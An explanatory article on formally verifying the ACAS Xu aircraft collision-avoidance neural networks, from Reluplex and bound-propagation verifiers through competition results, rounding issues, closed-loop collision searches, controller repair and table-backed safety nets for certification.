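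| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | Holds for 1 network | 28 h |
| 10 | Intruder far away: Clear of Conflict | Holds for 1 network | 5.5 h |

The 35 violations of property 2 came from a problem with the property. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so a drone already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, an input at which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

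Property 7 has the largest input region of the ten. It allows any direction and heading, any distance up to 60,760 ft, and nearly the full range of speeds. Reluplex could not finish checking it. Property 3 covers a tiny part of that space, and Reluplex checked it in about 11 minutes per network.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, a property that can be stated without knowledge of aviation. A network is locally robust at an input if changing each coordinate by up to δ never changes the advisory. They tested one network at five arbitrary inputs. At three of them, the advisory was stable for every δ up to 0.1, the largest value tested. At the other two, it was stable for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05. The slowest of these proofs took about four hours.

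### Bounds and case splitting

Most of the best current verifiers start by computing bounds, the simplest of which are intervals. For x between −1 and 3, relu(x) lies between 0 and 3 and relu(x − 1) lies between 0 and 2, so y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1) lies between −2 and 3. The upper bound is far too high because, as with x − x earlier, the method does not account for both terms depending on the same x.

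Splitting at the two points where a ReLU changes state gives three cases:

- If x is between −1 and 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y = 0.
- If x is between 0 and 1, only the first is active and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is between 1 and 3, both are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

So y is at most 1. In the third case, the verifier has to keep x as a symbol so that it cancels. Intervals would again allow y up to 3, since relu(x) can be 3 and relu(x − 1) can be 0.

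Splitting on every ReLU is too expensive for 300 of them, so verifiers first try to get more out of the bounds. Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. On this range, relu(x) never exceeds 3(x + 1)/4, the line that joins its two end points. And relu(x − 1) is never less than α(x − 1), for any slope α between 0 and 1. Therefore

y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4 − α(x − 1)

With α = 0, the right-hand side can be as large as 3, which is no better than the bound from the intervals. With α = 1, the maximum is 2. With α = 3/4, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.5 for every x. So a verifier can halve the bound by choosing a better slope, without case splitting.

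To lower the bound from 1.5 to 1, it still has to split. If it splits at x = 1, the second ReLU outputs zero in the left half, and the line bounding the first from above becomes (x + 1)/2, which is at most 1. In the right half, y = 1 as before. It now needs two cases instead of three.

In branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if that bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the region, computes bounds for each part, and continues to split only the parts that remain undecided. It can split on the state of a ReLU or on the range of an input. Input splitting is attractive for the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs.

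The verifier α,β-CROWN runs such bound computations on graphics processors, which can handle many parts at once, and finds good slopes by gradient ascent. NeuralSAT combines bounds with clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. When a combination of ReLU states leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. PyRAT encloses the possible values in zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat faces that can capture dependencies between variables. On small networks, it also splits the inputs.

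### The networks as a benchmark

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020, using standard file formats and cloud computers of equal cost. Its ACAS Xu benchmark applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the other six to a single network, making 186 tasks. The tasks include networks that Katz and colleagues deliberately left out, such as the three exceptions to property 3, so a violation isn't necessarily a fault.

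Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, allowed 116 seconds per task so that the whole set would fit into six hours. In 2017, Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours for each of its 41 successful proofs of property 1, though on different hardware. α,β-CROWN won the 2025 round over all benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

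*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark remained in the regular track in 2026, with the same 186 tasks and six hours. All 13 tools entered it. α,β-CROWN won the competition overall again, and vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University had produced vibecheck in two months, mostly by having the language model Claude Opus 4.8 write the code.

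These networks are now small by the standards of the competition. Each has about 13,000 parameters, whereas the largest network in the 2026 round, an image classifier, has 138 million. The team behind the Relusplitter benchmark considers many older tasks unable to distinguish between modern verifiers because they are either too easy or too hard. The benchmark rewrites existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. The 2026 round also added two new ACAS Xu benchmarks in a file format that, unlike the old one, can express properties over several networks or over several runs of one network.

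The competition also tests whether the verifiers' verdicts are correct. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They check each reported counterexample by running the network on it, but tools don't have to supply a proof when they report that a property holds. A wrong "holds" therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. To catch more of these errors, one benchmark contains only tasks with hard-to-find counterexamples, so any "holds" there probably indicates a bug. Kaulen and colleagues name independently checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

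### Proofs over real numbers and networks that round

Reluplex is sound and complete over the real numbers, but Katz and colleagues ran it in floating-point arithmetic, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of steps. After every 5,000 simplex steps, they measured the accumulated rounding error, and if it exceeded one millionth they recomputed the system from its original equations. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. A rounding error could therefore have made a "holds" entry in the table above incorrect.

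A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool has floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the network on the aircraft also rounds, so a proof over the real numbers may not hold for it, as in the SoftSign example.

The small network from before also shows how this can happen. Over the real numbers, relu(x) − relu(x − 1) is at most 1 for every x. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 16,777,216 come in steps of 2. If x is 16,777,218, the exact value of x − 1 is 16,777,217, which the format cannot store, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. The network then outputs 2, twice the proven maximum.

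An input this large is contrived. Rounding errors in a trained network are normally tiny, but they can still change the advisory when two scores are almost equal. The ten properties only require one score to be lower than another, by any amount. A proof with a margin would be more robust. If a verifier shows that some turn always beats Clear of Conflict by at least 0.01, and rounding is proven to shift each score by less than 0.005, the result carries over to the deployed network.

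Borderline cases were common enough to disrupt the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with exact checks and once allowing an error of one millionth. In the regular track, six of the seven tools had 7 incorrect results between them with the exact checks and 58 with the tolerance. The seventh, SobolBox, went from 55 to 437, but it relies on sampling and its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as unsound.

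Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance is problematic because it changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. The 2026 rules require the input of a counterexample to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that reported "holds".

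This makes the scoring reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues concede that it cannot settle borderline cases independently of the implementation, because their reference run also involves rounding. The alternative is to verify the deployed code itself, but the software verifiers that Manino and colleagues tried rarely succeeded, so this part of the gap remains open for most networks.

### Properties derived from aircraft dynamics

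Even without rounding problems, a proof is only as useful as the property it establishes, and the ten properties mostly describe what sensible advice looks like. In the states covered by property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more from at most 1,800 ft, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 20 ft to the side. If the aircraft have already lost their vertical separation, no advisory will keep them 500 ft apart. The proof of property 3 therefore gives some assurance that the network is consistent, but little evidence that it prevents collisions.

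Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had derived from the physics of flight. Julian and colleagues did this for VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system they based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X for commercial aircraft. VerticalCAS gives vertical advisories, so the results do not apply to the ACAS Xu networks. It has nine advisories and uses a separate network for each previous advisory. Each of the nine networks has six hidden layers of 45 nodes.

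The property is that the network never gives an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists. An advisory is safeable if it keeps the aircraft apart, or if a later advisory still can. If the network satisfies this property and the encounter starts in a safeable state, no near mid-air collision occurs in the model. This input-output property would therefore provide a closed-loop guarantee, which none of the ten properties does.

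Reluplex accepts only linear limits, but the edges of the safeable regions are parabolas, because the aircraft accelerate. Julian and colleagues therefore adapted the regions before the search:

- They divided the ownship's climb rate, from −100 to 100 ft/s, into 100 narrow ranges and used the worst value in each, which enlarges the region to search.
- They replaced the parabolas with short line segments on the cautious side of the curve. This enlarges the region a little more, so that no violation can escape.
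- They cut the resulting regions into thin slices of time, each with straight edges, and checked each slice separately.

The networks receive the time until the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally, but not the closing speed, which determines how long they stay that close. Julian and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft never separate again.

This produced 42,032 queries, which Reluplex answered in 11 hours on nine parallel threads. It found counterexamples in 3,957 of them (about 9.4%). About two thirds were states in which the network output Clear of Conflict although the situation required action. Some of these revealed serious faults, in which a collision was imminent and the network output Clear of Conflict throughout a large region around the state. A few could be artefacts, since a counterexample in the enlarged region may lie just outside the true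 region.

Many other counterexamples were on the border between two advisories. When an intruder is close and at nearly the same altitude, only a descent is safeable if the intruder is slightly higher, and only a climb is safeable if it is slightly lower. The two regions meet at a single point, so the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point. A trained network is an approximation and will always miss it slightly. Julian and colleagues conclude that no network can satisfy so strict a requirement in all situations.

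Julian and colleagues proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which gives the network a little leeway in when it switches advisories. The check would then ignore what the network does when only one advisory can still prevent a collision, and they had not yet determined how much of the safety guarantee would remain. They also left pilot delay to future work.

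## Closed-loop proofs and collisions for the ACAS Xu networks

None of the ten properties rules out a collision. To rule one out, a verifier has to follow the networks and both aircraft together for a minute or more, with a new advisory every second. In 2022, a search of this kind over the networks' whole operating range found that they can steer a drone into a collision that would not have happened without them. The search was feasible because it rounded the state of the aircraft to a grid, which makes a network almost as easy to check as a table.

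### Rounding the inputs to a grid

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed putting a rounding step in front of the network. Input quantisation replaces each input with the nearest value from a fixed list, so the controller computes

f(q(x))

where q is the rounding and f is the network. Only finitely many different inputs can then reach the network. To verify an input-output property, one finds every grid point to which an input in the region can round, runs the network there and compares the output with the property. This requires no bounds or case splitting, and it works for any kind of network.

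Jia and Rinard used a grid of 860,672 states, made from 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles, and 4 values for each of the two speeds. A single processor core ran a network with five hidden layers of 50 nodes on all the states in 0.384 seconds, and one with seven hidden layers of 100 nodes in 0.866 seconds. The same outputs can be checked against any number of properties without running the network again.

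For comparison, ReluVal, a verifier that computes symbolic bounds, took 0.622 seconds on the small network and 171 seconds on the large one for property 9 (the network must advise a strong left for a nearby intruder after advising a weak right), even though it ran on several cores. ReluVal therefore took about 275 times longer on the large network, while running through the grid took only roughly twice as long.

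Jia and Rinard trained two networks of their own instead of using the ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues had checked. The ACAS Xu developers could not release their training data for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard generated a similar table to train on with HorizontalCAS, an open-source imitation of the system. The smaller network chose the same advisory as the table at 96.9% of the grid points, and the larger one at 98.5%.

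Input quantisation also removes the problem of proofs over real numbers. Verification consists of running the network, so an engineer can use the same software and processor as the aircraft, and the results include every rounding error of that implementation.

The verified controller differs from the original. The angles on this grid are 9° apart and the speeds 50 m/s apart, so all the states in a fairly large cell get the same advisory, and the advisory can change abruptly at the cell's edge. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because it is equivalent to looking up the nearest entry in a table, a method that had worked well in earlier simulations of ACAS Xu. The quantised network is in effect a compressed table whose entries one can still check individually.

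The method depends on the small number of inputs. With ten inputs of 20 values each, the grid would have about 10 trillion points, and evaluating the larger network on all of them at the same speed would take about four months.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extended quantisation to the closed loop and applied it to the original 45 networks. They round the state of the aircraft (the relative position, the ownship's heading and both speeds) and then convert the rounded state into the networks' inputs.

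Bak and Tran model ideal conditions, under which they reason that the system should at least be safe. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed between 0 and 1,200 ft/s. The ownship also keeps a constant speed, between 100 and 1,200 ft/s. It knows the exact state, obeys every advisory at once and turns at exactly the advised rate, flying straight when the advisory is Clear of Conflict. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, just outside the range in which the networks operate. A collision here means a near mid-air collision.

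The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide the set of all collision states into small cells. With steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, there are 126,720 of them. Each cell has ten versions, because there are five possible last advisories, and the aircraft may either have been at the same altitude all along or have just lost their vertical separation. This makes 1,267,200 starting sets.
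2. Rewind the aircraft by one second under the last advisory. For a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear in the coordinates that Bak and Tran use, so this gives the exact set of earlier states.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that set, and discard the states in which they would have issued a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart.

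If every branch of the search ends before reaching the starting distance, no encounter can end in a collision, and the quantised system is safe. A branch that reaches the starting distance is a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

Such an encounter proves only that the quantised system fails. Bak and Tran therefore replay it from the same starting state with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, they halve one of the grid steps and search again. They prove that this process ends, either with a safety proof for the quantised system or with a real collision under the original networks.

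The model checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 ft/s can cross the whole 1,000 ft danger zone between checks. This doesn't invalidate the collisions that the search reports, but a safety proof in this model could miss a collision between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

### The collisions

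Over the full range of speeds, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The same collisions occurred when replayed with the original networks.

In one case, the ownship flies at 114 ft/s (78 mph) and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s (750 mph). If the ownship flew straight on, the aircraft would pass more than 4,000 ft apart. Instead, the networks command a weak right turn and keep the ownship turning for most of the next minute. The turn takes it into the intruder's path, and the aircraft pass about 250 ft apart. Bak and Tran find this case particularly concerning because the usual measure of a collision avoidance system, which compares the number of collisions in many simulations with and without the system, can hide it. A system can score well on this measure and still cause some collisions. The ACAS X table had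 a similar fault, in which the Do Not Climb advisory created the danger.

In another case, an intruder approaches from the front left at 1,113 ft/s while the ownship flies at 140 ft/s. The networks command a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range. Over the next 56 seconds, the ownship turns by about 100°, until it is flying in almost the same direction as the intruder, which catches up with it from behind. Bak and Tran suggest extending the networks' range so that the turn can start earlier. But in their model, the ownship could already have escaped by circling with strong turns to either side, staying at least 2,500 ft from the intruder's path. The networks' choice of turns seems more at fault than their range.

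Bak and Tran consider a jump in an angle input the likely cause of a third collision. The intruder is fairly slow, at 390 ft/s, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, so the input for its direction jumps from −180° to 180°, although the aircraft have barely moved. At that moment, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right.

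These results are for networks trained on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the collisions do not show that the current system is unsafe. It is unclear whether the networks introduced these faults or learned them from the table they were trained on, because that table is not public.

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and halved the grid steps for position and speed. Every branch of the search then terminated, completing a proof that covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. As far as Bak and Tran know, no earlier method had guaranteed the safety of these networks while varying all the operating conditions. The guarantee covers the quantised system, so an aircraft relying on it would also have to round its inputs in flight.

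The safe range ends close to 1,000 ft/s. When Bak and Tran tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, they found that the original networks allowed a collision at 964 ft/s. When the aircraft lost their vertical separation, they were 498.5 ft apart, only 1.5 ft inside the limit.

### What random simulation finds

An earlier evaluation of the networks simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and noisy sensors, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. That estimate does not show whether the noise or the networks caused the collisions. Bak and Tran repeated the experiment under their own ideal conditions, drawing starting states evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of the two vertical cases.

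With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch had an average of 17.07 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft lost vertical separation during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had no collisions. These rates are a poor guide to the risk in real traffic, where the mix of encounters is different.

The simulations also missed the more surprising cases. The table below compares the most extreme speeds, in feet per second, at which each method found a collision.

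| | 150 million simulations | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452 | 882 |
| Fastest ownship, changing altitude | 343 | 964 |
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 | 390 |

An engineer who saw only the simulations might have concluded that the networks are safe for any ownship faster than 500 ft/s. But 1.5 million runs without a collision only justify the claim that fewer than about two in a million such encounters end in a collision. That claim would have been true for the encounters with changing altitude, even though the networks are unsafe in them.

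### Forward reachability and false alarms

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards from the starting states. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for HorizontalCAS and for a version of VerticalCAS with smaller networks than the one Julian and colleagues had checked with Reluplex. They divided the state space into cells and used ReluVal to find which advisories a network might give anywhere in each cell. They then moved each reachable cell forward by one second under each of those advisories and marked every cell it touched as reachable. The calculation stops when it reaches a collision cell or when the set of reachable cells stops changing. In the second case, the system is safe for unlimited time.

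This method does not round the inputs, so its proofs apply to the unmodified networks, apart from floating-point errors, but it takes a lot of computation. Verifying HorizontalCAS required 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion ReluVal queries, which took 227 hours of processor time, even though Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the speeds at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. They also gave these networks the intruder's position as x and y coordinates, because distances and angles had led to loose bounds.

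The analysis proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart if they turn at exactly the assumed rates. Even a slight deviation from these rates made a collision cell reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts in the table and retrained the networks, which made them warn earlier and more often. With the new networks, the proof held for deviations of up to 0.2° per second.

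VerticalCAS tolerated more error. Against an intruder in level flight, the proof still held when the ownship's acceleration deviated by 5 ft/s² from the assumed values. But when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late, collisions became reachable. If the intruder is slightly higher, the system orders a descent. A pilot following an older order to climb may pass above the intruder, and the system reverses its advice just as the pilot begins to descend. Forbidding a second reversal restored the proof.

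The method can mark a collision cell as reachable even when no collision can happen. Suppose a network correctly outputs a left turn in one half of a cell and a right turn in the other half. The method assumes that either output can occur anywhere in the cell, so it also includes trajectories in which the ownship turns towards the intruder.

The cells add more error. Suppose they are 100 ft wide and the distance between the aircraft shrinks by 10 ft every second. After one second, distances that started in the cell from 900 to 1,000 ft have shrunk to 890–990 ft. This range overlaps the cell from 800 to 900 ft, so the method marks that whole cell as reachable. One second later, it adds the cell from 700 to 800 ft. After five seconds, it reports that the aircraft could be less than 500 ft apart, but this would actually take at least 40 seconds.

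Julian and Kochenderfer ran into this problem when they gave both aircraft the same speed. The proof failed because the errors let the intruder come closer in the calculation than it could in reality. Smaller cells reduce the errors but increase computing time.

Bak and Tran's backward search avoids these errors because each rewound set is exact. With the same fixed speeds, it proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, or roughly two hours of processor time if all 128 virtual processors were busy. The comparison is not quite fair because the search verified the quantised system.

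*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) follows encounters flown by the ACAS Xu networks forwards in continuous time, so it cannot miss a collision that happens between one second and the next. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s, at the same altitude. The ownship first detects the intruder when it is 8,000 ft away. Clavière and colleagues divided the starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes and followed each separately. If a proof failed, they split the box into eight and tried again, up to twice. The calculation took about 12 days and proved 90.3% of the starting states safe.

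The other 9.7% may contain real collisions, false alarms or both. To limit computing time, the method merges neighbouring boxes whenever it has more than five to follow, and the larger boxes make false alarms more likely. Most of the unproved states were in encounters where the intruder approaches from the front left or front right, for which the method proved only about 75% of the starting states safe. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state.

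*Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, defines ten encounters to verify, including a head-on approach and an intruder that catches up from behind. Their tool, NNV, represents the reachable states as star sets, which are flat-sided shapes that keep track of how the variables depend on one another. It verified that the ownship stays safe in all ten encounters, but only for small sets of starting positions. In the encounter with an intruder from behind, NNV ran out of memory when the position was uncertain in two directions, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues varied only one coordinate. The ownship in that encounter flies at 463 ft/s and the intruder at 900 ft/s. The proof is consistent with the collision that Bak and Tran found, because theirs occurred at different speeds, 114 and 1,100 ft/s. Verifying a few encounters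 therefore gives little evidence about safety in the rest of the operating range.

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for closed-loop verifiers, includes a category for neural network controllers. Its tasks are still hard for the tools, even though the controlled systems have few variables. In one task, Docking2D, a spacecraft has to approach a docking point safely. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the 2025 round could certify the controller for the full set of starting states over the required 40 steps.

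### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, an engineer can retrain the controller on the failed cases, but this may create new failures elsewhere. Forbidding the last action before a crash often doesn't help, because by then the crash may be unavoidable. If a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop, for example, the repair has to change an earlier action.

Kresse and colleagues automate this with ReachECO, where ECO stands for *engineering change order*, a small late change to a finished circuit. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take a single action in each. Kresse and colleagues used Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which are trained by gradient descent like ordinary neural networks but consist of small lookup tables wired into a circuit. These controllers round their inputs by design, so the action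 in every cell is known exactly and the verifier only has to compute bounds on the plant's motion.

ReachECO computes the reachable set forwards until a box of states reaches a collision. It then searches for another action that would keep this box safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches there for an action that leads to safety for two steps, and so on. When it shows that a group of states cannot avoid a collision, it adds them to a losing set and then treats them like collisions.

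Repairs for different failures can conflict, because each cell can have only one action. A constraint solver therefore searches for a combination that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO adds the result to the circuit as a patch that detects the changed cells and corrects the output there. The controller stays the same everywhere else, just as changing one leaf of a decision tree leaves the other leaves the same. The procedure always ends with either a certified controller or the verdict "unknown".

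Kresse and colleagues first tried ReachECO on a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. The starting states covered about 96% of those from which braking can still prevent a crash. ReachECO repaired all five controllers they had trained and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took 19 seconds on average when ReachECO was given only the collision states, and 2 seconds when it was also given the full losing set, whose boundary is the stopping distance. With the losing set, it changed about 8% of the controller's actions. Retraining the same kind of controller with the same information changed 97% and took 25 seconds.

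For Docking2D, Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers of their own and certified them for the whole approach, which can take more than 850 steps, from a larger set of starting states than the competition uses. Repair and verification took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes in only 5 cells. The third had violated the safety limits in about 24% of simulated runs, and ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. They did not certify the competition's own network, which is of a different type, so the result supports choosing a controller that is easy to verify more than it shows a better way to verify existing ones.

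In their last example, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. The simulated cars had almost never entered some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether these cells contained rare real failures or the loose bounds had raised a false alarm. Responding to a false alarm changes a controller that was already safe, but this may be worthwhile to get a proof if only a few cells are affected.

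ReachECO has the usual limits of forward reachability. Kresse and colleagues describe their bounds on the plant's motion as fairly coarse and specific to each benchmark, and the search requires a lot of computation when the mistake that causes the crash happens many steps earlier. They tested ReachECO only on systems with few variables, not on the ACAS Xu networks.

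## A network with part of the table kept as a fallback

ReachECO corrects a controller only in the cells where it fails. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar approach for the ACAS Xu networks in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). Their system uses a network wherever a verifier can show that it agrees with the original lookup table, and keeps the table's entries for the rest. They designed it for certification, the process in which a manufacturer shows an aviation authority that an aircraft system meets the safety rules.

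### Checking agreement box by box

The table's cut-points divide the input space into boxes. With three inputs, a box might contain all states with a distance between 1,000 and 1,200 ft, an intruder direction between 9° and 18°, and an intruder heading between 90° and 99°. The table stores scores at its eight corners. For each box, Damour and colleagues check that

decisions(network, box) ⊆ decisions(table, box)

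The left side is the set of advisories that the network can output anywhere in the box, and the right side is the set that the table gives for the box. The symbol ⊆ means that every advisory in the first set is also in the second.

If the table advises a strong left turn at all eight corners, the network must advise one throughout the box. If the table advises a weak left at some corners and a strong left at the others, the network may advise either anywhere in the box, but never Clear of Conflict or a right turn.

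DeepPoly, a verifier that computes bounds, checks each box first and either proves the property or leaves the box undecided. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then check the undecided boxes. For each network design, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the exact solvers took between 48 and 63 hours. The undecided boxes were mainly where ACAS Xu orders a turn.

Every box that fails verification goes into a *safety net*, a stored extract of the table. In flight, a check module determines whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table entries, and otherwise it runs the network. If the network is correct in a box but the verifier can't prove it, the only effect is that the system stores a box it didn't need.

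The engineers worked out the list of boxes in advance and the table covers every state, so the check module does not have to detect dangerous situations. Other fallbacks are harder to design. Lal, McKinnis and colleagues switch an aircraft between a neural network and a classical regulator that is known to be safe only within a certain zone. Their system has to switch to the regulator early enough for the aircraft to recover within a fixed time.

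### How much of the table remains

Damour and colleagues trained their networks on the whole table and encouraged overfitting, since the networks will never have to reproduce any other table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.4% and 95.8% agreement with the table for two of the designs. Advisories beyond 10,000 ft raise these averages, because 95% of them are Clear of Conflict, which is easy to learn. Within 5,000 ft, only 15% are Clear of Conflict, most of the others are strong turns, and the networks make more mistakes.

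To keep the computation manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s, and assumed that the aircraft had already lost their vertical separation. This left 304,000 boxes. Covering all speeds would take 121 times as many, about 36.8 million.

The published figures for the safety net conflict. Damour and colleagues calculate 24 bytes per stored box and a total of about 4 kB for each of their two chosen designs. That is about 170 boxes, so the verifiers would have proved more than 99.9% of the 304,000. Christensen and colleagues attribute safety nets of 162 kB and 39 kB to the same paper, which would mean that 97.8% and 99.5% of the boxes passed. For the networks that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex, Damour and colleagues give 974 kB, or about 13% of the boxes, so retraining evidently helped a lot. The 24 bytes hold only the limits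 of a box, so the table scores inside it need additional space.

The memory figures for the networks differ even more. Damour and colleagues state that the original networks reduced the memory from 4 GB to 150 MB, and Christensen and colleagues report 122 and 218 MB for the retrained ones. But one of the retrained designs has the same shape as the original networks, which fit into 2.4 MB. Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the 2021 paper, gives a much more plausible 3 MB in her slides. At 3 MB, the networks reduce the memory by a factor of more than a thousand, and the safety net for the two fixed speeds adds little memory.

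A safety net for all speeds could be much larger than the networks. If 2% of the 36.8 million boxes failed, and the limits of each five-dimensional box took 40 bytes to store, the safety net would take about 29 MB. This is still less than 1% of the size of the table.

### What agreement with the table guarantees

Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs will be exactly the same as the table's, but their check establishes this only for boxes in which the table gives a single advisory, about 87% of the total. In the other 13%, the check accepts any advisory that the table gives at a corner of the box. If one corner has a strong left and another a strong right, the network can pass even if it gives a strong right at a point where the table would give a strong left. These boxes lie on the borders between advisories, where a network is most likely to be wrong. This leeway probably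 explains how a network can disagree with the table at more than 4% of the grid points while failing in so few boxes.

The guarantee also applies only at the two fixed speeds. Damour and colleagues argue that these are the worst case most of the time, because the advisories are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. This suggests that results would be similar at other speeds, but does not prove it.

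If the hybrid system agreed exactly with the table in every state, the aircraft would follow the same trajectories as with the table, so any closed-loop proof about the table would also hold for the hybrid system. The table's faults would carry over too. A hybrid system built from the table for piloted aircraft would repeat the questionable entries that Jeannin and colleagues found. A safety net could remove the collisions that Bak and Tran found only if the networks introduced them and the table did not.

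Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because it belongs to a standard that the authorities have recognised. They do not try to prove that the table is safe. They consider the ten properties of Katz and colleagues insufficient for certification, partly because those properties have no explicit link to the collision avoidance standard.

### Storing single grid points

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the open-source imitations of ACAS X. They replaced the box check with a simpler one that runs the network at every grid point and stores each point where its advisory is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point, as Jia and Rinard's quantised networks do, instead of interpolating like the original table. The safety net guarantees exact agreement with the table at the grid points.

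| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Size of a plain list, one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS Xu table, but these systems have far fewer states. HorizontalCAS, for instance, fixes both speeds at 200 ft/s. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison. Since the system rounds every state to a grid point, it needs only the best advisory at each point, which fits in one byte. A list of these advisories would be smaller than either safety net and would contain no errors to correct.

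A more compact format for the exceptions would reduce the VerticalCAS total to an estimated 20 MiB, but storing two advisories per byte would shrink the list to about 17 MiB, so the networks save no space at this scale. They may save space for the full ACAS Xu, for which Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion grid points per network. Christensen and colleagues describe their results as a demonstration of the method and expect a full-scale safety net to be much larger.

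### Standards for software and for machine learning

Manufacturers usually obtain certification by following standards that the authorities accept. For airborne software, the main one is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety, and the higher levels require more evidence. Developers must trace every requirement to code and the code back to the requirements, then verify the code, mostly by review and testing.

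A supplement, DO-333, allows formal analysis to replace some of these reviews and tests. The manufacturer has to justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold. Some tests on the actual processor are still needed, because a proof about a program does not show that the hardware executes it as assumed.

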